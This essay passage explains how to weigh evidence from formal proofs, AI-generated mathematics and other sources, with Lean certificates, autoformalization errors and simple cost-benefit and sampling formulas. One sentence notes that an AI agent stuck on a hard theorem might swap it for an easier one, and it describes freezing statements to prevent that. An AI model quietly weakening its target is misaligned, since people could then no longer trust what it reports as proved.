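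Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in $n$ and $d$, such as $n^2d$, is always larger than the diameter. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026; not the Kalai who studied hallucination) recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to settle this in 2010. OpenAI's proof shows that no such polynomial exists. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so in its traditional form it must sometimes take an enormous number of steps.

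Nobody can check this by drawing the polytope, because the smallest one in the proof has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. But the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, believes the result because of the certificate and writes that she has "not looked at the proof".

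She is right to believe it, because a good argument makes its author's authority irrelevant. But the certificate covers only the theorem. The number of dimensions came from what she calls "the robot", and her view that the result has limited practical importance comes from her knowledge of how real software works. A reader can't assume that everything else in a post about the theorem is as certain as the theorem itself.

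Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, explains that a verified proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes an AI tool that translated an inequality into Lean. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, quickly produced a correct proof of the translated statement, but that statement was not the one the mathematicians intended. The translation used whole-number division, which discards remainders, so 3/2 became 1 and $n^{3/2}$ became $n$. If $n$ is 100, the intended value is 1,000, but the translation gives 100.

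Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough. He thought a person might have noticed that the result was suspiciously easy to prove. He also expected someone would have caught the mistake later, when trying to use the inequality in a larger proof.

Mistakes like this are common enough to affect research on AI. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 defects that a computer could confirm in five popular collections of Lean problems. Some statements were false, and others were vacuous, meaning their assumptions can never all be true. For example, any theorem about numbers that are both even and odd is easy to prove, because no such numbers exist. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models from different companies to judge whether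 a translation is faithful, but models can share a misunderstanding.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people who think they have proved something to check that the project compiles, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that it proves what they claim. The axioms matter because someone could add the conclusion as an extra axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A computer can do the first two checks, but a person has to do the third. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends further precautions if the proof might be deliberately misleading.

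In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that AI agents took about 48 hours to write 414,000 lines of Lean for one theorem about fluid flow. Before the agents start on the proofs, he has the most important statements written in Lean and "frozen" so that the agents can't change them. Otherwise, an agent that struggled with a hard theorem might replace it with an easier one. Someone who wants to trust the result only has to read the main statement and its definitions, not the 414,000 lines.

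Even a formal proof takes time to check, because someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and 42% had complete Lean certificates. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this match. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues".

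If you can't read Lean, you can read laterally by looking up what specialists with no stake in the company think. Huiberts and Gil Kalai, who had both thought about such problems for years, accept the Hirsch result. If both rely on the certificate, though, their agreement doesn't count as two independent checks of the proof. Their judgement is most useful on whether the theorem is the one people had been asking about.

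### When is a check worth the trouble?

Few everyday claims need this much care. A check is worth making when

$$p \times L \times c > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $L$ is what you would lose by acting on it if it is, $c$ is the chance that the check catches the error, and $k$ is what the check costs, including your time.

Suppose a chatbot advises you on a tax deduction. You think there is a 5% chance it is wrong, a mistake would cost you $2,000, and looking up the official guidance would catch an error 80% of the time. Checking saves you $80 on average, which justifies the effort even if it takes an hour. If a mistake would cost only $50, checking saves $2 on average, which may justify a quick search but not a phone call.

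Further checks are worth less. If the official guidance agrees with the chatbot, the chance that the advice is wrong drops to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 1\%$$

A second check that is just as good and independent of the first is therefore worth about $17. It makes sense to start with the cheapest check that has a good chance of finding the error and stop when the next one would cost more than it is worth.

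The rule assumes that a check never rejects a true claim. Suppose the tax guidance is so confusing that you reject good advice 10% of the time and lose a $500 deduction. This costs you $0.95 \times 0.10 \times 500$, or about $48 on average, which reduces the value of the check from $80 to about $32.

You will rarely know these numbers exactly, but you often don't need to. The chance of an error might be 2% or 10%, while the loss can range from a few pence to somebody's life, so the loss usually determines how much checking is worthwhile. Caulfield gives a rough version of the same rule in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, which says that readers can stop once they have some context and have seen the evidence on both sides, but should continue if they plan to share the claim, if something important depends on it, or if it has stirred a strong emotion.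 Emotion isn't in the formula, but people are probably more likely to accept a false claim when it makes them angry.

Caulfield also thinks most checks should take 30 to 60 seconds. He stood by this advice in an interview with AACE, an association for educational technology. His interviewer recalled him comparing it to brushing your teeth, which is better done briefly every day than thoroughly at weekends. A check this short can be worth making even when the claim is probably true and not very important.

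### What a spot check can tell you

Checking every claim in a long document can be slow. Caulfield once checked 50 claims in a report over a long weekend, even with a language model's help. If a model has written you a report with hundreds of claims, you may prefer to check a random sample.

Suppose you check 20 randomly chosen claims and find nothing wrong. The formula for a model that has answered $n$ test questions without an error works here too. With $n = 20$, the highest error rate that you can't rule out with 95% confidence is

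$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

If one in seven of a document's claims is false, a check of 20 claims chosen at random will still find no errors about 5% of the time, so a clean result leaves an error rate of roughly one in seven as the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the document contains exactly 100 claims, the limit is slightly lower, at 12 false ones, because you have already confirmed 20 of them. If one of the 20 claims you check is false, you can't rule out an error rate of 22%.

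These figures hold only if you choose the claims at random, for instance by numbering them and letting a computer pick. People tend to check whatever is easiest to look up, which is also what a model is most likely to get right, so they overestimate its accuracy. Choosing claims because they look suspicious leads you to underestimate it.

A spot check treats all claims alike. In a report on whether to buy a house, you would want to confirm the flood risk and the length of the lease whatever the sample showed. It makes sense to check every claim the decision depends on, then sample the rest to learn how careful the writer or model was.

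### Human sources and the cost of ignoring a good one

These formulas apply to both human and machine sources. If your brother-in-law is also wrong about tax deductions 5% of the time, checking his advice is worth the same $80. Most people would feel rude doing it, and that discomfort adds to the cost $k$, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right.

Published work by experts can need checking too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when the company Axiom Math formalised one of the longest proofs in mathematics, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. In medicine, about 8% of papers' descriptions of other research are seriously wrong, according to the review by Baethge and Jergas. If you copy ten such descriptions without opening the papers, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is seriously wrong is

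$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\%$$

But the inputs can differ between people and models. A colleague can often tell you where she read something, so her claim is easier to check. A model may be more likely to invent details on an obscure subject, which makes $p$ larger.

Distrust also has drawbacks. In Dietvorst's experiment, people who bet on their own forecasts earned, on average, over a fifth less than they would have by betting on the formula's. Someone who refuses to use a reliable model loses out in a similar way but may never notice, because they don't see the good advice they missed.

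Suppose you ask a model 100 small questions and it answers 95 correctly. Each right answer saves you $20, and each wrong one costs you $100. If you accept every answer, you save $1,900 and lose $500, for a net gain of $1,400. You would give up that gain by ignoring the model, unless you had another source. If you could check each answer for $1 and catch 80% of the errors, you would spend $100 to avoid $400 in losses. At $6 a check, you would spend $600 to avoid the same $400, so accepting the answers unchecked would be better.
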